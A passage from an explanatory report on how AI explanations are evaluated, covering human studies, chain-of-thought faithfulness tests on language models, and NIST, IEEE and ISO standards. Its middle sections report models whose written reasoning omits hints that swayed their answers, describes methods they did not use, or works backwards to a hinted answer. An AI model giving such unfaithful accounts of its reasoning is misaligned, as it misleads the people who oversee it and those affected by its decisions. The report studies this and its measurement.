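When people judged meals and the AI was wrong, those who saw similar meals were much better at rejecting its advice. The prediction task did not show this difference. Buçinca and colleagues think this is because people have to pay attention to the explanation to predict the AI, but can judge a meal without reading it. In a follow-up, 11 people judged meals while thinking aloud, which probably made them pay attention, and 8 preferred the similar meals, as people in the prediction task had.

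Explanations helped overall. People judged 46% of meals correctly on their own, 68% with an AI's advice, and 74% with advice and explanations. But they could have done about as well by copying the AI every time. The AI was simulated, so the study measured how useful the explanations were, not whether they were accurate.

The advantage of examples doesn't hold everywhere. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a stock-trading experiment by Cau and colleagues. When the AI was confident but wrong, people overrelied on it more often with examples than with explanations based on features or rules.

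Other recent studies also found that the benefit depends on the task, and *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a reason. It reanalysed two earlier experiments in which people worked with an AI. Explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive texts but did little to help them judge whether a text was positive or negative. In the second task, the explanations contained little useful information that people didn't already have. The paper recommends testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply what they lack. For example, a loan officer who has already noticed a delinquency in the file may learn little from an explanation that highlights it.

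Language models can write explanations for almost any task, but these have had mixed effects too. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared different kinds of help and found that these explanations gave the best results on logical problems stated in words, but the best kind of help varied strongly with the task. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) counted how many people made more accurate decisions than the AI advising them. With the AI's prediction alone, 24 of 80 people did. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with explanations written to persuade. The analysis was exploratory, but it gives no reason to think that more convincing explanations lead to better decisions.

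People in most of these experiments also get more practice than someone refused a loan. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a meta-analysis, includes ten studies that gave participants feedback on their performance, on tasks from predicting reoffending to sorting recyclables. With such feedback, people can learn when to distrust a system, which an applicant with a single refusal letter has no chance to do.

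### Ratings and confidence

People's satisfaction with an explanation has been a poor guide to their performance. People judging meals with AI advice preferred the AI that listed ingredients, even though it made them worse at rejecting wrong advice. Satisfaction is easier to measure than performance, however, and Phillips and colleagues list several published questionnaires for it.

Hase and Bansal's students rated explanations from 1 to 7 according to how well they showed why the model "thought what it did". For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in the student's prediction accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. That range includes zero, so the ratings may have been unrelated to accuracy. An explanation that combined four methods got some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve predictions.

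Confidence can mislead in the same way. Hong and Roth's volunteers rated their confidence in their predictions at 3.21 out of 5 without explanations and 4.38 with them, although their accuracy barely changed. Some volunteers relied on a plausible detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. One read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred from it how the model would judge police officers.

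Ratings can still show whether readers find an explanation tedious, which matters because few people will read a tedious explanation, however much it would help them. But a lender that wants to know whether applicants understand its letters has to ask them questions that have right and wrong answers.

### Does understanding mean being able to predict?

Simulation tests are based on the assumption that people understand a model if and only if they can predict it, but people can sometimes do either without the other.

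A reader can predict well from a misleading cue. If a debt collector's note always accompanies a delinquency, a reader who looks for the note will predict the lender's past refusals as well as one who looks for the delinquency itself. Forward simulation on the lender's records therefore can't distinguish the two readers, but a counterfactual question can if it asks what the lender would decide with only the note removed.

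The usefulness of a prediction test depends on how hard its questions are. In Hong and Roth's study, volunteers' accuracy before they saw any explanation ranged from 36% to 82%, depending on how the researchers had changed the question. If a tester asks only easy questions, nearly everyone may score well with or without an explanation, so the test may not show whether the explanation helped them understand the model.

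Second, a reader can understand a model but lack the time to compute its output. Phillips and colleagues say a person should be able to do the simulation in a reasonable amount of time, but what is reasonable depends on the reader. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that someone at a patient's bedside must understand an explanation quickly, while a scientist may have hours. People who did badly with the eight-feature formula may have understood that each feature adds or subtracts money but been unable to do the sum in their heads. Some of Hase and Bansal's students also found it hard to remember what they had learned, because they couldn't look back at the examples.

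Giving people a calculator would solve this problem, but they could then put numbers into the loan formula and get the right score without noticing that short history and high utilization affect it only when they occur together. It might be better to ask which single change would help the applicant most, which requires no calculation.

Third, some readers need to contest a decision rather than predict other decisions. Suppose the delinquency on the applicant's record belongs to someone with the same name. The applicant needs to learn that the lender relied on it and recognise that it is wrong. A tester could plant a false entry in a mock credit file, show people the refusal letter, and count how many dispute that entry. This again needs no reference explanation, because the tester knows which entry is false. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed something similar, a collection of loan cases in which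 a system's outputs would have to help a lawyer decide whether there was discrimination.

An applicant who can dispute the delinquency still benefits from predicting whether winning the dispute would change the decision. Removing the entry lowers the score only to 6.5, which is still a refusal. Without that prediction, the applicant may win the dispute and be surprised by a second refusal.

Correctly predicting a model's output is good evidence of understanding for readers whose job is to anticipate the model, such as a loan officer who advises customers before they apply. Other readers should be tested on the task they face.

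### When a false explanation is easy to understand

Readers usually can't tell whether an explanation they understand is true. Dembinsky and colleagues note that when a heat map looks odd, people can't be sure whether the explanation or the model is faulty. A heat map that looks sensible could also be a false account of a bad model.

Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment with the bail model that used race and gender shows how much an explanation can change readers' trust. They asked 41 law students whether they trusted the model enough to deploy it. Each student saw either the model's real rules or one of three surrogates, all of which matched at least 97% of its decisions. Of the students who saw the real rules, 9.1% trusted the model, as did 10% of those who saw a surrogate that mentioned race and gender. Trust rose to 70% with a surrogate that left both out, and to 88% with one that left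 both out and cited earlier jail terms and missed court dates, which the students had said a bail model should consider.

Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is very large. It appeared even though the researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. In a separate test, six students could question the model from several angles, including how it treated different races, and only one trusted it.

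The surrogate that the students trusted most would do well on a test of meaningfulness, because it consisted of short if-then rules and anyone who followed them would predict 98.2% of the model's decisions. The students wrongly believed that the model used the reasons they had read. More careful reading would not have helped them, because nothing in the rules revealed the role of race and gender.

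Lakkaraju and Bastani measured stated trust, but the meals experiment shows that the choice of explanation can also affect what people do with a model's advice. When the AI was wrong, people gave the same wrong answer 52% of the time with lists of ingredients and 37% with similar meals. Each question had only two possible answers, so any wrong answer in these cases matched the AI's.

A lender can test meaningfulness by asking readers what a letter implies and comparing their answers with the letter, then test accuracy separately by comparing the letter with the model. The letter that gives low income as the reason, when the loan model never uses income, would pass the first test and fail the second. An ordinary simulation test would show only that readers had predicted the model's behavior wrongly, not whether the letter was unclear or inaccurate.

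## Reasons that language models write for their own answers

The lender can easily refute the letter that cites low income by looking up what the loan model uses. Suppose the lender replaces that model with a large language model that reads each application, decides, and writes the letter. The lender no longer has a formula to compare the letter with, and the reasons come from the same system that made the decision.

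A language model writes one token at a time and computes each token from the text so far. The same network produces "refuse" and later "because of the late payment", but through different computations, so producing the answer doesn't guarantee that the model will explain it accurately. The explanation will be fluent whether or not it is accurate. It will also make many claims at once, about the applicant, which facts mattered and how they combined, and some of these can be right while others are wrong.

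Even for a simple sum, a language model can describe a different method from the one it used. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary calculation with a kind of lookup table for sums like "something near 36 plus something near 60". When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

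### Before or after the answer

Claude wrote that description after its answer. Reasons written afterwards can't have influenced the answer, so at best they correctly report what did. The model can also see the answer when it writes them, and it can make a plausible case for almost any answer.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer, known as chain of thought, can influence the answer because it becomes part of the model's input. Developers train "reasoning models" to write a lot of it. But the answer may still depend on something the reasoning leaves out, or hardly depend on the reasoning at all.

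Researchers often overlook that a model's chain of thought may not accurately describe its computation. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025. In 21.7% of them, the method or a safety argument relied on the reasoning being an accurate account of the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

The main tests are easiest to compare on a single prompt:

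> An applicant has had credit for one year, is using 90% of it, has one late payment and has had five recent inquiries from other lenders. Should the lender (A) approve or (B) refuse? Reason step by step, then answer.

Suppose the model writes that the late payment and the inquiries point to financial trouble, and answers B.

### Adding a cue

The most common test plants a reason in the prompt and checks whether the model mentions it:

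1. The tester runs the prompt as it stands and gets B.
2. The tester adds "A senior loan officer thinks the answer is A" and runs it again.
3. If the answer changes to A, the added sentence probably caused the change, provided the model normally gives the same answer to the same prompt.
4. The tester checks whether the new reasoning gives the officer's opinion as a reason.

The tester thus has a reference label for one reason without a full list of reasons. The result is the share of changed answers whose reasoning mentions the cue.

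Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, they arranged the multiple-choice options so the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on new questions even when it was wrong, which lowered their accuracy by up to 36% on a set of tasks. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' reasoning supported the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern. Both models are long obsolete, but researchers still use the test.

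*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length doesn't indicate that reasoning is complete.

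Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models (which anyone can download) with 498 questions. The rate at which models mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It was 53.9% for hints that played on deference to a person's opinion and only 35.5% for one other kind of hint.

The newest measurements, from August 2026, show that the place and form of the cue also matter. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. In one scenario, a county board votes on resettling Afghan refugees, and the cue reveals whether the user is liberal or conservative. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as an email search. The cue was either a plain summary or raw material, such as the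 emails themselves, from which the model had to infer the user's politics. The researchers looked for a stated decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter requirement than a mention of the cue.

All 15 models stated the decision more often when the cue was in the user's message than when it was in tool output, and more often for plain summaries than for raw material. The difference between user messages and tool output ranged from 0.08 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. A single percentage for a model therefore means little without a description of the cue.

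A low rate matters less if the model rarely follows the cue, so Gema and colleagues also calculate

unstated use = (share of answers that follow the cue) × (1 − share of those with a stated decision)

On every model, unstated use was 0.03 to 0.21 higher for cues in tool output than for cues in the user's message. Instructing the models to name the source of every relevant fact narrowed this gap on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because unstated use rose for cues in the user's message.

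The cue may not have influenced some of the answers counted as unstated use. The scenarios had cues for both sides, so a model that ignored them and picked a side could match the cue half the time. Across the four conditions, 43% to 58% of answers matched. Gema and colleagues counted only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

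Researchers can also detect false reasons without planting cues. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models ordinary questions both ways round, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models systematically answered yes to both, with a coherent argument each time, which suggests that a bias towards "yes" drove the answers. The rate was as high as 13% for one model, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on. The same Claude model failed to mention three-quarters of the hints in Anthropic's study, so the two tests measure different failures.

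Results also depend on which text the tester reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a cue had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning referred to the cue but the visible answer did not. An applicant would normally receive only the visible answer, so a good score for the reasoning wouldn't mean the letter was accurate.

### Editing the stated reasons

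A tester can also change the reasoning instead of the prompt. In the loan example, the tester replaces "the applicant has one late payment" with "the applicant has no late payments" in the model's reasoning, lets the model continue from there, and checks whether the answer changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues designed several versions of this test, which cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake into it, reword it, or replace it with dots.

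If the model still refuses, the late payment may not have affected the decision, or the other reasons may have been enough for a refusal. The small loan formula, for example, still refuses the applicant at 6.5 points without the delinquency, which had added 3. A tester who can see the model's probabilities should therefore check whether the probability of refusal fell.

The model can also ignore the edit and answer from the prompt, which still lists a late payment. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) object that the test assumes the model needs its reasoning. In Lanham and colleagues' experiments, the reasoning improved performance only slightly. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that still answered 12 for the square root of 144 after the tester had deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12". Models often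 have several ways to reach an answer and can use another when a tester removes one, so the deleted step may still have contributed to the original answer.

A changed answer is also ambiguous, because the edited reasoning may be text the model would never have written. The model may be reacting to how unusual the text is, much as an image classifier reacts to grey patches.

Sometimes a reader can tell, without editing the written reasoning, that it doesn't show how the model reached its answer. In another of Barez and colleagues' examples, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, in the next step without mentioning the change. Anyone who followed the written steps would get the wrong perimeter, so the model must have got 13 some other way.

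When a model writes its reasons after its answer, editing the reasons cannot change the answer. The tester can instead edit the facts in the application and compare each fact's effect on the answer with the effect that the reasons imply. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) does this for concepts in a question. GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but the uncertainty ranges were so wide (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5, 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o) that the ranking could easily be wrong.

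### Predicting new cases with a second model

A second language model can take the place of the human readers in a simulation test. For the loan prompt, it works like this:

1. The first model refuses the applicant and explains why.
2. The tester chooses a similar application, for example one with no late payment and a two-year credit history.
3. The second model sees both applications and the first decision, and predicts the decision on the new application.
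4. It predicts again after reading the explanation.
5. The first model decides on the new application, which shows whether each prediction was right.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9/30, or 30%. A negative gain means the explanations misled the second model.

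They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. Five language models, including some of the 18, made the predictions. Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. The gain varied even more by subject, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes.

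One advantage over cue tests is that the tester doesn't have to find a cue that still sways the model. Mayne and colleagues say newer models resist such cues better, which leaves fewer cases to study. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company concedes that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

Some explanations were bad despite the average gain. Depending on the model, between about 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car run into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, the model chose to swerve into the men.

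To test whether any sensible explanation would help, whoever wrote it, Mayne and colleagues substituted explanations from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. They take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. That may be right, but the models that wrote the substitutes had no access to GPT-5's computation, and their explanations still provided almost nine-tenths of the gain. Most of a good score therefore shows that the explanation is useful, which doesn't establish that the model reported its own reasons.

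The result also doesn't show that people would benefit as much, because all the predictors were language models.

### A benchmark where the model supplies the answers

In the benchmark from *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, May 2026), the explanation determines the questions. The language models explain another system, so the benchmark tests written reasons but not self-explanation. The systems are three programs that play Crafter, a survival game. One seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. In each of 41 scenarios, a user asks, for example, why the program is making a pickaxe instead of a sword.

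An evaluator model reads the explanation and writes five predictions. Each consists of a claim from the explanation, a change to the game, and the action the program should take after the change if the claim is right. The researchers then make the change and run the program. The evaluator chooses what to test, but each prediction is scored against the action the program takes.

Explanations from Kim and colleagues' method scored 0.46, against 0.20 for the best existing method. Their method splits a draft into claims and tests doubtful ones on the program before sending the explanation. When they replaced the tests with a general instruction to reflect on the draft, the score fell to 0.18. A language model with no tools for examining the program scored 0.99 for fluency but 0.14 for faithfulness, so fluency was no guide to faithfulness. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because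 the method and the benchmark both check claims by changing the game.

An evaluator can make a wrong prediction from a true statement or a correct one from a false statement, so 0.46 does not mean that 46% of the statements were true. In the small loan formula example, "The delinquency counted against the applicant" is true, but an evaluator might infer from it that the lender would approve the same applicant without the delinquency, when the formula would still refuse. "Low income caused the refusal" is false, but an evaluator might use it to correctly predict another refusal for a poor applicant who happens to have all four adverse factors.

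The evaluator also writes five predictions for each explanation, however many statements it contains, and these predictions differ between explanations. An explanation that covers only a few simple behaviours may get easier predictions. Each prediction has to name the program's exact action, so 0.46 does not mean "worse than a coin toss". Kim and colleagues recommend using the score only to compare methods under the same evaluator. A smaller evaluator gave lower scores, although their method still ranked first.

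Another problem in their tests on tabular data is that a high score can come from knowing the subject instead of the classifier. The evaluator only had to predict whether a change would raise or lower a probability, so guessing would score 0.5. A language model without tools scored 0.74, slightly above the 0.70 of Kim and colleagues' method, probably because general knowledge was enough to guess what the classifiers had learned. On the COMPAS data about defendants, its score fell from 0.78 to 0.54 when the researchers retrained the classifier without the number of prior crimes.

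### Intervening on the model's internals

All these tests use only the model's inputs and outputs. A tester with access to the model's internals can look for influences that are missing from the written reasons. For the loan prompt, the tester records the network's activity with and without the loan officer's opinion. The tester then runs the prompt with the opinion again, but replaces the activity at selected points with the activity recorded without it. If the answer returns from A to B, those points carried the opinion's influence, and the tester can check whether the written reasons include it.

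Tracing a model's internal activity can reveal things that its written reasoning doesn't show. In another experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers gave Claude a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. Claude wrote what looked like a derivation of 4. When researchers traced its internal activity, they found that it had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

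The drawbacks are mostly practical. Detailed methods require a lot of computation on large models, while methods that require less mainly find correlations. Changing one part of a network can disturb others, and blocking one route to an answer can appear to have no effect because the network uses a second route. Someone also has to describe the internal activity in words before comparing it with the stated reasons, and that description can be wrong too.

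### What an omission proves

A model's stated reasons can be true even if they leave out a cue. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that cue tests wrongly classify incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A network computes many things at once, and a short text has to leave most of them out.

They began with three small models and examined reasoning that had failed the cue test. When they replaced all of it with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and up to 60% in one. They also sampled the reasoning repeatedly. When the cue was a Stanford professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts almost 90% of the time. Extra attempts hardly helped when the cue was hidden in metadata. The result for the professor's opinion suggests that the model can mention that cue, but a user normally sees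 only one attempt.

Their best evidence comes from mixing prompts and reasoning. Let p be the probability of the answer that the cue suggests. Then

direct effect = p(cue, old reasoning) − p(no cue, old reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no cue, new reasoning) − p(no cue, old reasoning)

where the model wrote the old reasoning without the cue and the new reasoning with it. Suppose the probability of approving the loan applicant is 10% to begin with. It rises to 30% if the tester adds the officer's opinion but keeps the old reasoning, and to 60% if the tester leaves out the opinion but supplies the new reasoning. The direct effect is 20 points and the indirect effect is 50. With the professor's opinion as the cue, Zaman and Srivastava found a clear indirect effect on all three small models and all three question sets, even though the new reasoning didn't mention the professor.

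This shows that such reasoning isn't just added to a decision already made, but that doesn't make it an adequate explanation. The model refused the same applicant on the same facts before the officer's opinion appeared. The new reasoning may have led the model to approve, but it doesn't explain why the model started arguing for approval. An auditor needs to know that to tell whether staff opinions sway the model.

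Testers can at least record more than whether the cue appears. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) distinguishes among reasoning that relies on the cue, reasoning that mentions but dismisses it, and reasoning that never mentions it. It also looks for reasoning that supports the correct answer but ends with the cued one. If the loan model's reasoning supported refusal but its answer was "approve", a reader could see that something was wrong without knowing about the cue.

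Parcalabescu and Frank's main objection is that nearly every test that uses only the model's outputs measures self-consistency, meaning whether a model's answers and explanations fit together. A faithful explanation has to be consistent with the model's other outputs, but a consistent one may still misdescribe how the model works. When they ran several tests on 11 open models and five tasks, the results differed widely. Their own measure compares how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, but it doesn't check what the explanation claims about those words. They class it as a measure of self-consistency too, though one that comes closer to the model's workings.

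How much this objection matters depends on the claim. If the letter implies that the lender would have approved the applicant without the late payment, rerunning the application without it tests that claim. If the letter describes the steps the model took to reach its decision, as Claude did with 36 + 59, consistent outputs aren't enough to show that the description is accurate.

### Who checks the judges?

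Most of these tests require reading thousands of texts and deciding whether each one mentions a cue or gives it as a reason. Researchers usually use another language model as the judge, and the choice of judge can change the result.

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 texts in three ways: with a keyword search, with a keyword search followed by a vote of three language models, and with Claude Sonnet 4. In each case, a hint had changed the model's answer. The percentages that counted as faithful were:

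| | Keywords | Keywords and vote | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All texts | 74.4 | 82.6 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5 | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5 | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| Hints that play on deference to a person | 96.8 | 97.3 | 53.9 |

Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 models under the vote but seventh under Sonnet. Much of the disagreement arises because a keyword search finds any mention of the hint, while Sonnet had to decide whether the hint was a reason for the answer. For hints that appeal to deference, 883 texts passed the vote but failed with Sonnet, and only 2 failed the vote but passed with Sonnet. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% with Sonnet and 94.8% with the vote, so its 39% in Anthropic's study is hard to interpret without knowing how that study's judge worked.

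Researchers can check a judge against human labels, which can be valid here because the question is only what a text contains. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) compared Google's Gemini with four people on 100 pieces of reasoning by models that control robots. Gemini agreed with the majority on 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the question, and mostly did about as well as an additional human annotator. Zaman and Srivastava's judge agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but it found only 31% of the texts that mentioned the hint, and when it reported a mention, it was right only 36% of the time. They reran two of their comparisons without any text that contained the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

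Simple agreement is misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

*NOTAI.AI* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector of AI-written text that uses a language model to turn its SHAP values into a short explanation. Two other models, a Gemma and a Qwen, judged whether the explanation correctly stated the direction of each feature's influence. They agreed on 94.9% of explanations, but kappa was only 0.13, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

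Both figures are right. The published rates imply these counts for the 454 explanations that both models judged:

| | Qwen passed | Qwen failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma passed | 429 | 19 |
| Gemma failed | 4 | 2 |

Gemma passed 98.7% of these explanations and Qwen passed 95.4%. They gave the same verdict on 94.93% of them, but two judges passing explanations at random at those rates would agree about 94.2% of the time, so kappa is (0.9493 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418), or about 0.13. Both judges passed most explanations, but of the 25 that at least one judge failed, both failed only 2.

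Kappa is unstable with so few failures. It would have been 0.43 instead of 0.13 if all six of Gemma's failures had been among Qwen's 21. Other statistics correct for chance differently. One of them, AC1, would be about 0.95 for the same text-detector judgments, so the AC1 of 0.751 that Gema and colleagues report for their two judges does not show better agreement than a kappa of 0.13.

Better agreement wouldn't show that the judges were right, either. An automatic check of all 500 explanations found no errors of direction, so Qwen's 21 fail verdicts must be either false alarms or responses to wording mistakes that the check missed. The researchers excluded another 46 of Qwen's judgments because they were unreadable. Even a correct pass would show only that the explanation matched the SHAP values, which could themselves be inaccurate.

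A sample with almost no bad explanations can't show whether a judge would notice one. The researchers could reverse the direction of one feature in half the explanations, then count how many of these errors each judge catches and how many sound explanations it rejects.

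## How later standards treat accurate and meaningful explanations

Several bodies have published documents on AI explanations since NIST's 2021 report. Most of NIST's ideas reappear in them, often under other names. But in the freely available text, only NIST's own later documents cite its four principles, so similar ideas in the other documents don't prove that NIST influenced them.

### What each kind of document obliges anyone to do

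None of these documents is a law. A voluntary framework, such as NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), contains suggested practices, and organisations can adopt all, some or none of them. An IEEE guide also describes possible approaches without requiring any. IEEE reserves mandatory requirements for its standards, and an organisation must meet all of a standard's requirements to claim conformity.

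ISO and the IEC, which write international standards together, publish a technical specification when a subject is still developing or when their members can't yet agree on a full standard. Nobody has to adopt one. Under the drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement for anyone who adopts the specification, "should" marks a recommendation, and "can" marks only a possibility.

European harmonised standards are voluntary too, but they have a legal effect. The European Commission requests them from CEN and CENELEC, the main European standards organisations. Once a standard is listed in the EU's Official Journal, a system developed in line with it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, according to the JRC, the Commission's research centre.

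A contract can also make any of these documents binding. For example, a bank could require its software supplier to follow an ISO specification.

### NIST's risk management framework

NIST's January 2023 framework for helping organisations manage the risks of AI lists "explainable and interpretable" as one characteristic of trustworthy AI. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the framework's chapter on these characteristics, defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms by which a system operates, and interpretability as the meaning of the system's output given its purpose. Explainability can show how the system made a decision, while interpretability can show why it made that decision and what the decision means to the user. Transparency, a separate characteristic, can show what happened.

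The chapter refers readers to the four principles, and to a NIST report on the psychology of the subject, for help describing why a system made a particular prediction. The framework doesn't restate the principles, and it sorts explanations by the question they answer, whereas the 2021 report also judged their quality. It keeps the Meaningful principle as advice to fit descriptions to the user's role, knowledge and skill. Neither definition requires an explanation to be correct.

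NIST's framework defines accuracy as a property of a system's results. It uses an existing international definition, the closeness of results to the true values or to values accepted as true. NIST adds that accuracy measurements should always come with clearly defined and realistic test sets. Applying this definition to explanations would require reference labels.

NIST also states that this part of the framework assumes people perceive a risk because they can't make sense of a system's output or put it in context. That is a weak foundation, because a false explanation can change perceptions as well as a true one can. For example, most of the law students who saw a surrogate without race or gender trusted a bail model that used both.

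Under MEASURE 2.9, one of the actions listed in the second part of the framework, NIST expects an organisation to explain, validate and document its model, and to interpret the output in context. The validation applies to the model, not the explanation, so a credit model that predicts defaults well could pass even if the software that writes the refusal letters invents the reasons.

NIST goes further in the Playbook, a companion collection of suggestions. It warns that explanations may not accurately summarise complex systems, and suggests testing their fidelity, consistency, robustness and resistance to manipulation. The references for this action include the 2021 report, Slack and colleagues' attack on LIME and SHAP, and Buçinca and colleagues' experiments with meals. This brings the accuracy principle closer to a test, but the Playbook doesn't specify how to measure fidelity or what score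 is good enough.

NIST also suggests asking users and affected people, before deployment, whether explanations are "accurate, clear, and understandable". Their answers about accuracy would mostly measure plausibility, because applicants can't see the model's real reasons. NIST recommends explaining systems with a variety of methods, but doesn't say what to do when the methods disagree, as they often do.

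MEASURE 1.1 may do more for accuracy, although it does not refer to explanations. It calls for organisations to document any characteristic of trustworthiness that they will not or cannot measure. A lender following it would have to record that it had never tested whether its letters were true. Under the 2021 report, the same lender could simply have said it followed the accuracy principle.

The framework treats knowledge limits separately from explanations. Under MAP 2.2, an organisation documents its system's knowledge limits. Under MEASURE 2.6, it shows that the system can fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond those limits. The 2021 principle was stricter and required the system to operate only within its limits. If a company applies to a lender whose model covers only individuals, the principle rules out a decision by the model. The framework might also accept a system that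 scores the company anyway, as long as a loan officer catches the case before it causes harm.

NIST is still revising the framework, according to its web page *AI Risk Management Framework*. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, none of which concerns explanations. The web page also announces an April 2026 concept note for a version aimed at critical infrastructure. NIST plans to update the Playbook after the framework, so the 2023 wording on explanations remains in place for now.

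### IEEE's guide and its unfinished standard

IEEE (2024) approved IEEE 2894, a guide to explainable AI, in February 2024. According to its public summary, the guide covers what explainable AI is, which types of method suit which situations, and how to evaluate the methods' performance. The summary doesn't mention NIST.

The IEEE summary doesn't specify whether "performance" means how accurately a method describes a model or how much it helps people. It describes the field's aim as making results "more understandable to humans", which is closer to meaningfulness. In 2020, IEEE had asked NIST for a full definition of accuracy, but its own summary doesn't provide one. In any case, a lender can follow a guide and still choose whichever measure it likes.

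P2976, IEEE's *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, is more ambitious. IEEE re-authorised the project in November 2025 and had not finished it by June 2026. The standard will set mandatory and optional requirements for calling a method or system explainable, with one class for partially explainable systems and another for fully or strongly explainable ones. NIST's Explanation principle has no such classes.

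A grade could help a bank buying software, but a system's grade doesn't show that each explanation is accurate. The small loan model would probably reach the top class under any sensible requirements, because anyone can read its formula. A clerk could still send a letter that wrongly cites low income. IEEE could address this by requiring tests of the explanations themselves, but the published scope doesn't show whether it will.

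### How ISO and the IEC define an explanation

ISO/IEC (2025) published the most detailed of these documents, the technical specification TS 6254, in September 2025. The full text costs 204 Swiss francs, but a free preview contains all the definitions and the opening clauses. The preview does not cite NIST, and its definitions credit only other ISO and IEC documents, but it leaves out the bibliography.

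Three of the definitions depend on one another:

- A rationale is information, or an analysis of it, "based on which decisions are made". For a single decision, it identifies causes that affected the system's decision process.
- A justification is information, or an analysis of it, that is "sufficient to choose a given decision". It involves no assumption about which causes affected the decision process.
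- An explanation is the result of expressing a rationale or a justification in a way that people can understand.

(In research papers, "rationale" often means selected features. ISO's rationale can take other forms, but it has to identify causes.)

An explanation can satisfy ISO's definition and fail NIST's accuracy principle, because ISO's definition accepts a justification. Suppose the lender's written policy forbids loans to anyone who earns less than $20,000, and the refused applicant earns $18,000. The model never uses income and refused the applicant because of the four adverse factors. A letter that cites low income gives a justification, since the policy alone is enough to refuse the loan, but it doesn't reflect why the model produced its output or how the model works. If the applicant finds a better-paid job and applies again, their score will still be 9.5 points above that of an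 applicant with no adverse factors.

The definition doesn't specify whose criteria count, so a defender could reply that low income is not sufficient for this system to refuse anyone, because the model ignores it. But even if the grounds must be sufficient by the system's own criteria, a justification can give the wrong reasons. Suppose the lender adds a first step that refuses everyone with a delinquency before the model calculates anything, and that step refuses the applicant. The applicant's other three factors add up to 6.5 points, and the lender refuses anyone with 5 or more. A letter that names those three factors therefore gives sufficient grounds by the system's own criteria, although the system never used them.

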